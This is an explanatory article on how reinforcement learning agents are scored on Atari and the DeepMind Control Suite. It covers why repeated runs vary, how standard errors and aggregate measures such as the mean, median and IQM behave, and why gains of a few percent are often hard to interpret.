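# Small score differences in reinforcement learning benchmarks: reading results on Atari and the DeepMind Control Suite

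## How agents are scored on Atari and the DeepMind Control Suite

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Researchers compare reinforcement learning algorithms on shared sets of tasks, called benchmarks. Two of the most common are a collection of Atari 2600 video games and the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of tasks in which simulated bodies have to balance, swing, reach or run. Papers often report that a new algorithm scores a few percent higher than an earlier one. How much such a lead means depends on how the scores are produced.

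### Agents, episodes and runs

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is what it acts on. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a screen image, and picks an action. The environment then produces a new observation and a number called the reward. An episode is one attempt at the task, such as one game of Pong or 1,000 time steps of simulated walking. The raw score for an episode is its return, the sum of its rewards.

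Most agents maximise a discounted return during training, in which a reward counts for less the later it arrives, but papers report the plain sum of rewards. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) therefore asks authors to state the discount factors used in both training and evaluation. The difference can be large. The DreamerV3 agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) uses a factor of 0.997 per step, so a reward 333 steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

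A run is one complete, independent training of an agent on one task, from random initial network weights until a fixed budget of steps is used up. The seed is the number that starts a run's random number generators, and so fixes the initial weights and the program's other random draws. "Five seeds" in a paper means five runs. Papers make claims about algorithms, but scoring one trained agent over a hundred episodes mostly measures that agent and reveals little about what the algorithm would produce if someone trained it again.

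### Model-free and model-based agents

A model-free agent learns which actions lead to high reward directly from its experience in the environment. Two that appear in many results tables are PPO, a general-purpose algorithm that researchers often use as a baseline, and DrQ-v2, which learns control tasks from images and randomly shifts those images during training to learn more from each one.

A model-based agent also learns to predict its environment. Reinforcement learning researchers often define the learned predictor, or world model, narrowly, as a function that gives the next state from the current state and action, together with a predictor of the reward (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *World Models*). In the usual training loop, described in *Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024), the agent collects data in the real environment, the world model trains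 on all the data so far, and the agent then practises inside the world model, "in imagination", before the cycle repeats. Researchers like this approach because imagined practice uses no real environment steps.

Three agents of this kind recur in recent comparisons, and they differ mainly in what the world model predicts and how:

- DreamerV3 compresses each observation into a compact code and predicts the next code with a recurrent network, which carries a memory forward from step to step. One network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much reward will follow. Both learn from imagined sequences about fifteen steps long.
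- STORM follows DreamerV3's general design but predicts with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.
- DIAMOND, the agent of Alonso and colleagues, predicts the next screen image itself. It starts from random noise and cleans the noise up in three steps, with a separate network to predict reward and the end of the game.

Some agents, such as EfficientZero, instead use a learned model to search through possible futures before they act. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimistic World Models* that these agents often beat those trained in imagination but need more computation. A claimed record may apply to only one type of agent. Alonso and colleagues, for example, claim the best mean score "among agents trained entirely within a world model" and leave the comparison with EfficientZero and BBF, a strong model-free agent, to the appendix.

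### Atari

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced the software through which agents play Atari games. It connects a learning program to a console emulator, sends the emulator the agent's joystick actions and returns the screen and the reward. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) argues for using these games because they are varied, people find them challenging, and an independent party made them, so no researcher shaped them to suit an algorithm.

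In the long-standing setting, an agent trains on each game for 200 million frames (screen images). Agents usually choose an action only once every four frames, and the emulator repeats it in between, so this amounts to 50 million decisions. Atari 100k, introduced with an agent called SimPLe, allows only 400,000 frames, or 100,000 decisions, on each of 26 games, which is just under two hours of play per game. (Castro gives 38 hours for the long setting, which must be a slip for 38 days, since it has 500 times as many frames.) Atari 100k measures how much an agent learns from little experience. World models are supposed to be good at this, and most papers on them use the benchmark.

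Hafner and colleagues give the Atari 100k budget as 400,000 environment steps, and Alonso and colleagues give it as 100,000 actions, but these are the same budget in different units. Other settings do change the task, such as sticky actions, where the emulator randomly repeats the previous action, and whether losing a life ends the episode.

Raw Atari scores are not comparable between games. A good score is 20 in Pong and many thousands in Road Runner. Papers therefore rescale each game by two reference points, the score of an agent that presses buttons at random and the score of a human player:

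human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Hafner and colleagues report that DreamerV3 scores 1,118 on Alien in Atari 100k, where random play scores 228 and the human reference is 7,128. Its human-normalized score is (1,118 − 228) / (7,128 − 228) = 890 / 6,900 = 0.129, or about 13% of the distance from random play to the human reference.

The "human" is a single test gamer, employed for a 2015 paper on the Atari agent DQN, as Castro points out. The scale has no upper limit. In Boxing, the human scored 12 and random play 0, so DreamerV3's 82 becomes 6.8. Normalising also changes the percentage differences between agents, because it subtracts the random score first. If a rival of DreamerV3 scored 3% more raw points on Alien, about 1,152, its normalised score would be 0.134, nearly 4% higher than DreamerV3's.

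Many papers print normalised scores as percentages, which makes it easy to confuse percentage points with relative gains. Mete and colleagues modified DreamerV3 to explore more and report a mean of 152.68% against 97.45% for the original. They call this a 55% improvement, but the gap is 55 percentage points and the relative improvement is 57%. The confusion hardly matters for a gain that large, but with a score near 50%, a gain of three percentage points is a relative gain of 6%.

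### The DeepMind Control Suite

Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018) designed the DeepMind Control Suite so that scores would need no rescaling. Each task gives a reward between 0 and 1 at every time step, and each episode lasts 1,000 time steps, so every return lies between 0 and 1,000. A task combines a simulated body with a goal. For the pendulum, the reward is 1 whenever the pole is within 30 degrees of upright and 0 otherwise. For the two-legged "cheetah", the reward is its speed divided by 10 metres per second, up to a maximum of 1. DreamerV3's return of 614 on Cheetah Run corresponds to an average speed of about 6.1 metres per second, and a 3% higher return would mean running about 0.2 metres per second faster.

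Starting positions vary between episodes so that an agent can't memorise one sequence of movements. An agent's score therefore also varies between episodes, even after it has stopped learning.

The same task comes in two versions. With state input, which many papers call "proprioceptive" control, the agent receives a short list of numbers such as joint positions and velocities (17 for the cheetah). With image input, the agent receives only rendered pictures and must infer positions and speeds from them. For example, the model-free agent in *V-Simba* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) receives the last three colour frames at 84 by 84 pixels.

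Hafner and colleagues used the following budgets, and Mete and colleagues kept all of them except the long Atari one three years later:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Environment steps per run | Decisions by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, long setting | 57 | 200 million | 50 million |
| Atari 100k | 26 | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Control Suite, state input | 18 | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| Control Suite, image input | 20 | 1 million | 500,000 |

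Each action in the Control Suite lasts two time steps, which is why the numbers in the last column are halved. A million time steps is only 1,000 episodes.

The common scale does not make the tasks equally hard. According to *dm_control* (2020), the later description of the same software, a perfect 1,000 is usually out of reach, and a return below 800 is certainly short of the best possible. In Hafner and colleagues' results from state input, four algorithms score between 990 and 999 on Cartpole Balance, which leaves almost no room to improve. The same four score between 36 and 113 on Hopper Hop, where a one-legged body must hop forward. The choice of tasks also differs between papers. Mete and colleagues list 19 tasks for each type of input, while Kim and colleagues use 18 harder ones for images, so a "Control Suite average" can measure different things in different papers.

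### How a results table comes about

The figures in a results table are averages of averages, and the first step is to turn the episodes of one run into a score. Mete and colleagues ran 20 evaluation episodes at each regular checkpoint during training. Hafner and colleagues used no separate evaluation episodes for DreamerV3 on Atari 100k, though the five earlier agents in their comparison were evaluated that way.

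The second step averages the run scores on one task, which gives one cell of the table. DreamerV3's 1,118 on Alien, for example, is the average of five runs. The third step combines the column of cells into one or two aggregate scores, which appear at the bottom of the table and in the abstract. For Atari, each cell first becomes a human-normalised score. Across the 26 games, DreamerV3 has a mean of 1.25 and a median of 0.49, so the choice of aggregate matters a great deal. Another common choice is the interquartile mean (IQM), which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the run scores.

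In the results Alonso and colleagues report, DIAMOND's mean over the 26 games is 15% higher than STORM's (1.459 against 1.266). Its IQM is less than 1% higher (0.641 against 0.636), and they describe the two agents as on a par by that measure.

Summary rows in results tables can contain errors, so they are worth recomputing now and then. Hafner and colleagues' Control Suite table for image input lists a "task mean" of 861 and a "task median" of 786 for DreamerV3, but the mean of the 20 task scores in that table is 786 and the median is 861. The labels are also swapped in the table for state input. In the image table, the three best algorithms rank in the same order by mean and by median, while the two weakest change places. Anyone who compared DreamerV3's reported "mean" of 861 with a correctly computed mean for another algorithm would overstate DreamerV3's score by 75 points, far more than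 most of the gains that papers report.

### How many runs, and how far they spread

Researchers usually run an agent five times per task. Hafner and colleagues did so for Atari and the Control Suite, but used ten runs on two other benchmarks and one on a third, where more would have required too much computation. Alonso and colleagues also used five. The practice has changed little since. In *JEDI*, Lim, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran their world-model agent five times on each of the 26 Atari games and three times per task on a second benchmark. Kim and colleagues used five runs for their main results and three for tests of individual components, and noted that more seeds would make the estimates more precise. Mete and colleagues used ten for their main agent and five for everything else, citing limited computing resources.

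Computing time explains the small number of runs. One DIAMOND run on one game took 2.9 days on a single graphics card. Five runs on each of 26 games make 130 runs, or a little over a year of computing for one row of a results table. Lim and colleagues report 38 hours per run for their agent, against 98 for DIAMOND on the same type of card, but 130 runs of their agent would still take almost seven months on one such card.

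Two quantities describe how much the runs differ. Suppose five runs of one algorithm on a Control Suite task end with returns of 700, 760, 780, 820 and 840 (invented numbers). Their mean is 780. The standard deviation measures how far a typical run lies from that mean. Its calculation goes as follows:

- The five differences from the mean are −80, −20, 0, 40 and 60.
- Their squares add up to 12,000.
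- Dividing by 4, one less than the number of runs, gives 3,000.
- The square root of 3,000 is about 55, the standard deviation.

The standard error measures the uncertainty in the mean. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 55 / √5, or about 24.5. If a laboratory repeated the five-run experiment many times, the means would vary around the true average with a standard deviation of roughly that size. Adding runs shrinks the standard error, but halving it takes four times as many runs. The standard deviation stays about the same as runs are added, because it reflects how much the algorithm's scores vary from run to run.

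The shaded band around a learning curve means different things in different papers. Hafner and colleagues shade one standard deviation, Mete and colleagues shade one standard error, and Kim and colleagues shade a 95% confidence interval, a range built to contain the true average in 95% of repeated experiments. With five runs, a band of one standard deviation is more than twice as wide as a band of one standard error from the same data, so an algorithm can look much steadier than its rival only because its band shows the standard error.

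Suppose a second algorithm averages 803 over five runs on the invented task. Its score is 3% higher, but its 23-point lead is slightly smaller than the standard error of the first algorithm's mean. Published tables also contain differences of this size. Kim and colleagues removed one component of their agent at a time to measure what each contributes. Without residual connections, which let a signal skip a layer of the network, the average return over 18 Control Suite tasks fell from 0.467 to 0.453, on a scale where 1 stands for 1,000 points. They used three runs per task and labeled this 3% drop "mildly negative" in their table.

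So one row of a table stands 3% above another. What has the experiment shown about the two algorithms?

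## Why repeated runs of one algorithm score differently

To judge whether a 3% lead points to a better algorithm, readers need to know how much average scores can differ between sets of runs of the same algorithm. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, tested this with TRPO, a model-free algorithm and the forerunner of PPO. They trained it ten times on HalfCheetah, a running task much like the Control Suite's cheetah, and changed only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, which estimates how easily chance alone could produce such a gap, gave a p-value of 0.0016, well below the 0.05 threshold that researchers commonly use to identify a real difference.

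There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and a few are bound to give groups with very different averages. The experiment shows that a false difference of this size can happen, but not how often. Islam, Henderson and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, had already found that five-run averages of TRPO and DDPG, another model-free algorithm, were not reliably reproducible. They also noted that several well-known codebases included a search for the best random seed. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, pointed out that every paper Henderson and colleagues had reviewed used five seeds or fewer, as did Henderson and colleagues.

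### Where the randomness comes from

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, treat the score of a run as a random variable, like the result of a dice roll. Chance enters a typical run in at least five places:

- The weights of the neural networks start as random numbers.
- The agent explores by acting partly at random. DrQ-v2 adds random noise to its actions, and many Atari agents now and then press a random button.
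- Most of these agents store their experience in a replay buffer and train on small random batches from it. Two agents with identical buffers would still study the contents in a different order.
- The environment can be random too, as with the Control Suite's varied starting positions and Atari's sticky actions.
- Graphics cards add many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change from one execution to the next. Computers round after each addition, so the order affects the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

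World models add random draws of their own, such as the noise from which DIAMOND builds each image.

### How small differences grow

Image classifiers also start from random weights and see their data in random order, yet their results vary much less than those of reinforcement learning agents. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) measured variation as the width of the range containing the middle 90% of runs, as a share of the task's full scale. Across 100 runs of each image classifier, this range was at most 5% wide. For PPO, it averaged 33% near the end of training across 21 Control Suite tasks.

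One reason is that a reinforcement learning agent collects its own training data, while an image classifier's data are fixed. Suppose two runs differ only in that one finds a reward by chance in its first few episodes. Training on that reward makes the agent more likely to return to the same place, so it collects more examples of success. The other run fills its replay buffer with failures and has little to learn from. A world model compounds the problem, because it can only learn about situations the agent has reached, and the agent then practises inside it.

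Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, looked for the causes of failed runs in the Control Suite. They trained DrQ-v2 from images 40 times on each of five tasks. On Walker Walk, most runs learned to walk well, but several had made no progress after 500 episodes, and most of those still had not improved after 1,000.

A run's initial weights and first batch of random experience do not mostly determine its score. Bjorck and colleagues started pairs of runs from the same weights and the same initial experience and let everything else vary. If some starting points were simply bad, both runs in a pair should tend to do badly, but the correlation between paired scores was close to zero on all five tasks. With only ten starting points, the test could miss a moderate correlation. Runs also still failed when they started with an image-processing network that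 had already learned good features.

In the failed runs, actions stayed stuck near −1 or 1, the extremes of their range. All runs seemed to begin this way, but most escaped. DrQ-v2's actor produces a number and passes it through the tanh function, which squeezes any input into the range from −1 to 1. The tanh curve is almost flat for large inputs. Its slope is only about 0.01 at an input of 3, compared with 1 at zero, so changes to the network's weights barely change the action and the learning signal nearly vanishes.

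Bjorck and colleagues then rescaled the values entering the last layer of both the actor and the critic to a fixed length. The standard deviation between runs on Walker Walk fell from 350 to 7, and the average return rose from 769 to 962. Much of the variation on this task therefore came from a fixable property of the algorithm. A new algorithm can also raise an average mainly by failing less often, even if its successful runs are no better.

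### Fixing the seed

Reusing the same seeds did not remove this variation when Agarwal and colleagues tested it on Atari 100k. They trained DER, a version of the Atari agent Rainbow adapted to learn from little data, 100 times on each of the 26 games, then repeated the runs with the same 100 seeds. If the seed fixed the result, the correlation between the two sets of scores would be 1. The actual correlations ranged from roughly −0.2 to 0.3 depending on the game. Two unrelated sets of 100 scores would produce correlations of up to about 0.2 in either direction by chance, so for most games the seed was almost no help in predicting the score. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to non-determinism in graphics cards, and for this reason they count runs and not seeds.

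In some software, runs with the same seed do give the same result. *GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) describes a deterministic interface to a robot simulator, which was used to train a drone to hover with PPO. Five runs with the same seed ended with the same return, 18.43, and had identical network weights at every checkpoint. Five runs with different seeds had an average return of 18.08 and a standard deviation of 1.27, or 7% of the average. The environment's seed was the same in all ten runs, so this spread came only from the learning program.

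Reporting the same-seed group as "18.43 ± 0.00" would make the algorithm look perfectly reliable, because the five results are the same run repeated. That run also scored 2% higher than the average over different seeds. A fixed seed is useful for finding bugs and reproducing a particular run, but it doesn't show how the algorithm would perform on another seed.

Using the same seeds for two algorithms does not make the comparison fairer. Once the algorithms draw random numbers for different purposes or choose different actions, runs that share a seed have little in common. In the experiment by Bjorck and colleagues, even paired runs with the same algorithm, starting weights and early experience ended up nearly unrelated.

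### Runs and episodes

A reported score contains two kinds of variation. Different runs produce agents of different quality, and one trained agent gets different returns in different episodes. Let s_run be the standard deviation of the agents' true average returns, and s_ep the standard deviation of one agent's returns from episode to episode. With N runs and E evaluation episodes per run, the variance of the overall mean is:

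Var(mean) = s_run² / N + s_ep² / (N × E)

Averaging E episodes per run divides the episode variance by E but does not reduce the variance between runs. Averaging N independent runs then divides the sum of the between-run variance and this reduced episode variance by N. The standard error is the square root of the result.

A Control Suite task might have s_run = 100 and s_ep = 150, so that single episodes are noisier than runs. These values are invented but realistic.

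| Runs | Episodes per run | Run term | Episode term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10,000 | 450 | 102.2 |
| 5 | 10 | 2,000 | 450 | 49.5 |
| 5 | 100 | 2,000 | 45 | 45.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 225 | 35.0 |

Going from 10 to 100 episodes per run lowers the standard error by only 9%, while doubling the number of runs lowers it by 29%. Even with unlimited evaluation episodes, the standard error for five runs could not fall below 100 / √5, or 44.7. Evaluation episodes take little compute compared with training, so it makes sense to use plenty of them, but they can't replace additional runs.

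Treating all 50 episodes from five runs as independent measurements can make the standard error too small. The standard deviation of the pooled episodes would be about 180, and 180 / √50 gives a standard error of about 25, half the correct value. The safe method is to average each run's episodes first and then take the standard deviation of the five run scores, as in the earlier example with five returns. That standard deviation already includes the episode noise, so it doesn't need to be added again.

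Bjorck and colleagues evaluated each agent over ten episodes, and the noise from episodes was small compared with the variation between runs. This may not hold with only one or two episodes per agent.

### How wide the spread is

Bjorck and colleagues chose the five tasks with the highest variation relative to their scores, so the figures below are at the upper end for DrQ-v2. The last column gives the standard deviation after they combined several changes to stabilise the agent.

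| Task | Mean return | Standard deviation between runs | Standard error with five runs | Standard deviation after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot Swingup | 122 | 76 | 34 | 59 |
| Finger Turn Hard | 279 | 221 | 99 | 183 |
| Hopper Hop | 176 | 90 | 40 | 41 |
| Reacher Hard | 678 | 167 | 75 | 120 |
| Walker Walk | 769 | 350 | 157 | 6 |

A 3% gain on Walker Walk would be 23 points, about a seventh of the original agent's standard error with five runs. After the changes, the standard error would be about 3 points, so the same gain would be easy to detect.

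Tanaka and Mahmood ran four algorithms 100 times each on 48 Control Suite tasks. PPO and SAC are model-free, while TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2 use a learned model to plan a few steps ahead. On the 21 tasks where all four learned something, the average standard deviation between runs near the end of training was 133 points for PPO, 85 for SAC, 72 for TD-MPC2 and 34 for TD-MPC. The model-based agents varied less, but the four algorithms differ in too many ways to attribute this to the learned model. Even for TD-MPC, the standard error with five runs is about 15 points, or 3% of a return of 500.

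The spread can be wider on Atari, where games have no common maximum score. *MHWA* (2026) reports per-seed results for a world-model agent that learned from recorded play on 14 games. The researchers trained the agent three times and tested each run over 16 episodes per game.

| Game | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 3,320,456 | 1,078,587 | 673,156 | 1,690,733 |
| StarGunner | 7,800 | 24,000 | 25,500 | 19,100 |
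| Zaxxon | 700 | 2,800 | 0 | 1,167 |
| Time Pilot | 4,500 | 4,700 | 4,900 | 4,700 |

The best run on Atlantis scored almost five times as much as the worst. On StarGunner, one run fell short of the human reference of 10,250 while the other two more than doubled it. Scores on Time Pilot hardly varied. These agents trained on a fixed collection of recorded games, so the large spread cannot come from some agents collecting worse data than others. In a game like Atlantis, where an agent can keep scoring for as long as it survives, a small difference in skill may multiply the return.

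Variation between runs does not always affect a comparison. MHWA's interquartile means over the 14 games were 0.837, 0.922 and 0.844 in its three runs, so the best was 10% above the worst even after averaging over that many games. But the baseline JOWA-70M, which the researchers trained three times on the same data, scored only 0.565, 0.528 and 0.495. Differences between seeds are unlikely to explain so large a gap between the two algorithms.

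In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite parts of standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and they list the returns of individual runs. On the Control Suite task Quadruped Walk, the original SAC scored 936, 915 and 944, and the rewritten version scored 938, 936 and 945. They report improvements on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, including 0.9% on this one. The original's best run scored higher than two of the rewritten version's three runs.

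### Tasks with two outcomes

On some tasks, a run either finds the solution or never does, so the standard deviation describes the results poorly. PPO failed in about 30% of Tanaka and Mahmood's 100 runs on Pendulum Swingup, but the band of one standard deviation around the mean did not include the failed runs. With a 30% failure rate, a group of five runs has a 17% chance of containing no failures and a 16% chance of containing at least three, so two laboratories could run the same code and come away with opposite impressions.

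MountainCar, a small classic task, shows how this affects an average. An underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and it loses one point per time step until it reaches the top. An episode ends after 200 steps, so a car that never gets there scores −200. Li and colleagues first tested their rewritten version of DQN with three runs, which averaged −178.6 because two failed. They then ran the same program with ten seeds. Eight runs solved the task, with returns between −154 and −121, and two scored −200, so the mean was −144.9, almost 34 points better than before.

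A short calculation shows how easily this can happen. Suppose that each run has an 80% chance of success and that successful runs average −131, as these eight did. Three runs would then give the following results:

| Failures in three runs | Probability | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | −131 |
| 1 | 38% | −154 |
| 2 | 10% | −177 |
| 3 | 1% | −200 |

The first test by Li and colleagues was unlucky, but a result like that would happen about one time in ten. For a task like this, the number of successful runs is more informative than the average score. The original DQN scored −200 in all ten runs, so the comparison is 0 successes out of 10 against 8 out of 10, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

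Three runs leave much more doubt. In Li and colleagues' results on a simulated task where a robot arm inserts a peg into a hole, the original SAC scored 26, 5 and 3,425, and the rewritten version scored 4,607, 3 and 4,617. The reported improvement is 167%, mostly because the rewritten version learned the task in two of its three runs and the original in only one.

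## Combining many tasks into one score

Papers can use any of several formulas to calculate the aggregate score in their abstracts, and a method that leads by 3% under one formula can tie or trail under another.

### The measures

Suppose an algorithm trains N times on each of M tasks. Let x_mn be the normalised score of run n on task m, and let x̄_m be the average of the N runs on task m. Agarwal and colleagues define the following measures, and many papers now compute them with their software library, rliable:

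- **Mean** = (x̄_1 + x̄_2 + … + x̄_M) / M.
- **Median** = the middle value of x̄_1, …, x̄_M, or the average of the two middle values when M is even.
- **Interquartile mean (IQM)** = the average of the middle half of all M × N run scores, after dropping the lowest quarter and the highest quarter.
- **Optimality gap** = the average of max(0, 1 − x_mn) over all runs. It measures how far runs fall short of a target, usually 1, and gives no credit for exceeding it. Lower is better.
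- **Probability of improvement** of algorithm X over algorithm Y = the average over tasks of P(X_m > Y_m). To estimate P(X_m > Y_m), pair every run of X on task m with every run of Y and take the share of pairs that X wins. A tie counts as half a win.
- **Performance profile** F(τ) = the share of all M × N runs that score above τ. Papers plot it as a curve over a range of thresholds τ.

The mean and the median average the runs of each task first. The IQM, the optimality gap and the profile pool all the runs.

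An invented example has two algorithms, A and B, with two runs on each of four tasks:

| Task | Runs of A | Runs of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.6, 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.2, 9.0 | 1.0, 2.0 |

A's task averages are 0.05, 0.3, 0.7 and 5.1. They add up to 6.15, so the mean is 1.54. The median is halfway between 0.3 and 0.7, at 0.5. The IQM leaves out the two lowest runs (0 and 0.1) and the two highest (1.2 and 9.0), and the remaining four, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, average 0.5. The eight runs fall short of a score of 1 by 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0. These shortfalls total 3.9, so the optimality gap, their average, is 0.49.

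| Measure | A | A with 3.0 instead of 9.0 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.54 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| IQM | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

A's mean is more than twice B's, but B is better on every other measure. The run that scored 9.0 supplies almost three quarters of A's mean. Lowering that score to 3.0 would halve the mean and leave the other measures unchanged. B wins three of the four pairs of runs on each of the first three tasks and one of four on the last, so its probability of improvement over A is 0.625.

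The profiles show why the measures disagree. Three of A's eight runs score above 0.5, against four of B's, but two of A's runs score above 1, against one of B's, so the curves cross. Agarwal and Castro (2021), in *RLiable*, explain how to read the other measures off such a plot. If no score is negative, the mean is the area under the curve. The optimality gap is the area between the curve and the line at 100%, up to the target score. The IQM is twice the area of the slice between the heights of 25% and 75%. If one curve lies above another everywhere, the ranking is clear, but on large benchmarks profiles usually cross.

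### Where each measure goes wrong

A few games can dominate the mean. DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, and the model-free agent M-IQN both have normalised scores above 50 on James Bond in the long Atari setting. Over 55 games, that game alone adds about 0.9 to the mean, while an agent that played every game at the human level would have a mean of 1. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) traces the problem to the reference player, who did poorly on a few games such as James Bond, Crazy Climber and Video Pinball.

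Outliers matter in Atari 100k too. DreamerV3's score of 82 in Boxing, or 6.8 after normalisation, accounts for about a fifth of its mean of 1.25 over 26 games. If a modified agent scored 94 in Boxing and the same as DreamerV3 in the other 25 games, its mean would be 3% higher.

The median has the opposite weakness. With 26 games, it depends only on the 13th and 14th scores, so an agent could score zero on the 12 weakest games without lowering it. A small gain on a single game can also raise it. For example, DreamerV3's median is 0.49, and scoring 0.03 higher on one of the two middle games would raise it by 3%.

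The median is also biased when there are few runs, so it is too high or too low on average. Suppose an agent always scores 0.2 on one task and 0.6 on another, and scores either 0 or 1 on a third with equal probability. Its true averages are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5, so the true median is 0.5. With one run per task, the median is 0.2 if the agent scores 0 on the third task and 0.6 if it scores 1, which averages to 0.4. With two runs per task, the median averages 0.45. Luck on the third task changes which task is in the middle, and it can lower the median by 0.3 but raise it by only 0.1.

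Agarwal and colleagues measured this bias on Atari 100k by drawing small sets of runs from a pool of 100. For SPR, a model-free agent, the expected median with five runs differed from the value with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's 0.08 lead over the agent DrQ(ε). The size and direction of the bias depend on the algorithm, so it doesn't cancel in a comparison. Published medians on this benchmark also came from different numbers of runs, such as five for DER, ten for SPR and 20 for CURL. The IQM is much less biased. SPR's expected IQM changed by 0.006 between three runs and 100, while its expected median changed by 0.05.

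The IQM can hide failures on the hardest games because it drops the lowest quarter of runs. With five runs on each of 26 games, that quarter can include every run on six games. The IQM would then be the same whether the agent nearly learned those six games or failed at them completely. *SUN* (2026), a paper on agents that explore by seeking novelty, gives an example. On coverage, a measure of exploration, one version of the method ranks second by IQM but fifth by median, because some of its runs collapse on the two hardest mazes and the IQM drops them.

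The *SUN* paper counts this in the IQM's favour because the IQM is meant to show typical performance. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know how a typical run goes, but the dropped runs matter most to someone who needs an algorithm to work on every task. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) use the mean for that reason in *Position*. Agarwal and colleagues also propose the average of the lowest quarter of runs, which they call "difficulty progress". In the example above, it is 0.05 for A and 0.125 for B.

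The optimality gap includes the weak runs, but it depends on the target score. Once most runs exceed the target, the gap reflects only the few that fall short. Agarwal and colleagues suggest plotting the gap for a range of targets if there is no natural one.

The probability of improvement ignores the size of a gain. If every run of an algorithm beats every run of its rival on every task, the value is the same whether the gain is 1% or 100%. For small gains, the value mostly depends on how much the runs vary. Suppose an algorithm scores 3% better than its rival on every task, and both algorithms' scores follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation between runs is 10% of the average for both, the probability of improvement is 58%. If the standard deviation is 1%, the probability is 98%.

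Counting the games an algorithm wins has the same flaw, and it also counts near-ties as wins. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) introduces MeanQ-BBF, a modification of the model-free agent BBF. MeanQ-BBF beats a scaled-up BBF on 19 of the 26 Atari 100k games, with a 34% higher IQM, and beats the ordinary BBF on 15. If two algorithms were equally good, each would have about a 28% chance of winning 15 or more games, so the 15 wins are weak evidence by themselves. The paper also plots performance profiles, on which MeanQ-BBF's curve is the highest overall, most clearly on games of medium difficulty.

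Performance profiles avoid most of these problems because they show all the runs. With M tasks and N runs per task, a single outlier run can move the curve by at most 1/(M × N) at any threshold, which is less than 1% for 26 games with five runs each. But profiles don't produce a single number, and a 3% difference between two curves is hard to see.

### The ceiling in the Control Suite

Returns in the DeepMind Control Suite cannot exceed 1,000, so no task can dominate the mean as James Bond does in Atari. When returns are divided by 1,000, the optimality gap is one minus the mean. But the ceiling also leaves little room for algorithms to differ on tasks that all of them have nearly solved.

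Suppose two algorithms both average 950 on 15 tasks, but on five hard tasks one averages 400 and the other 480. The second is 20% better on the only tasks with much room for improvement, yet its average over all 20 tasks is only 2.5% higher, at 832.5 against 812.5. The IQM would show no difference, because it discards the lowest quarter of runs, which here all come from the five hard tasks. In a suite like this, a gain of a few percent can be important, and the IQM can miss it even though it works well on Atari.

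A small change in the average can also hide a large change on one task. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces the agent MR.Q and reports the effect of altering its components one at a time. In the state-input version of the suite, five of the twelve alterations moved the average over 28 tasks by 0.01 or less, on a scale where 1 stands for 1,000 points. Such a result could mean that no task's score changed, or that one task's score changed by up to 280 points. The results for individual tasks are needed to tell which happened.

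Recent papers deal with the ceiling by separating or dropping the easy tasks. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) splits 27 tasks into an easy-and-medium group and a hard group, which contains all the tasks with a simulated humanoid or dog. Kim and colleagues leave out the easy tasks, and *WarpSAC* (2026) reports only the humanoid and dog tasks. This makes differences easier to see, but also makes the reported gains larger than they would be on the full suite. The 2.5% gain in the example becomes 20% if the paper reports only the five hard tasks.

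Hard tasks can decide a comparison between families of agents. In the MR.Q experiments, DreamerV3 failed to learn the dog and humanoid tasks at all. If a 27-task benchmark includes seven of these tasks and DreamerV3 scores 0 on them, an agent that scores 400 on those seven and matches DreamerV3 on the other 20 will have an overall average about 104 points higher.

An algorithm can also score higher because it learns faster. If one algorithm reaches 950 after 300,000 steps and another after 600,000, a comparison at 500,000 steps will show a clear difference, and a comparison at a million will show none. Both results are correct, but the difference is in learning speed rather than final skill. The size of a gain therefore depends on the training budget, which can vary within a paper. *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* (2026), for example, trains for 500,000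 steps on 20 easy and medium tasks and for a million on seven hard ones.

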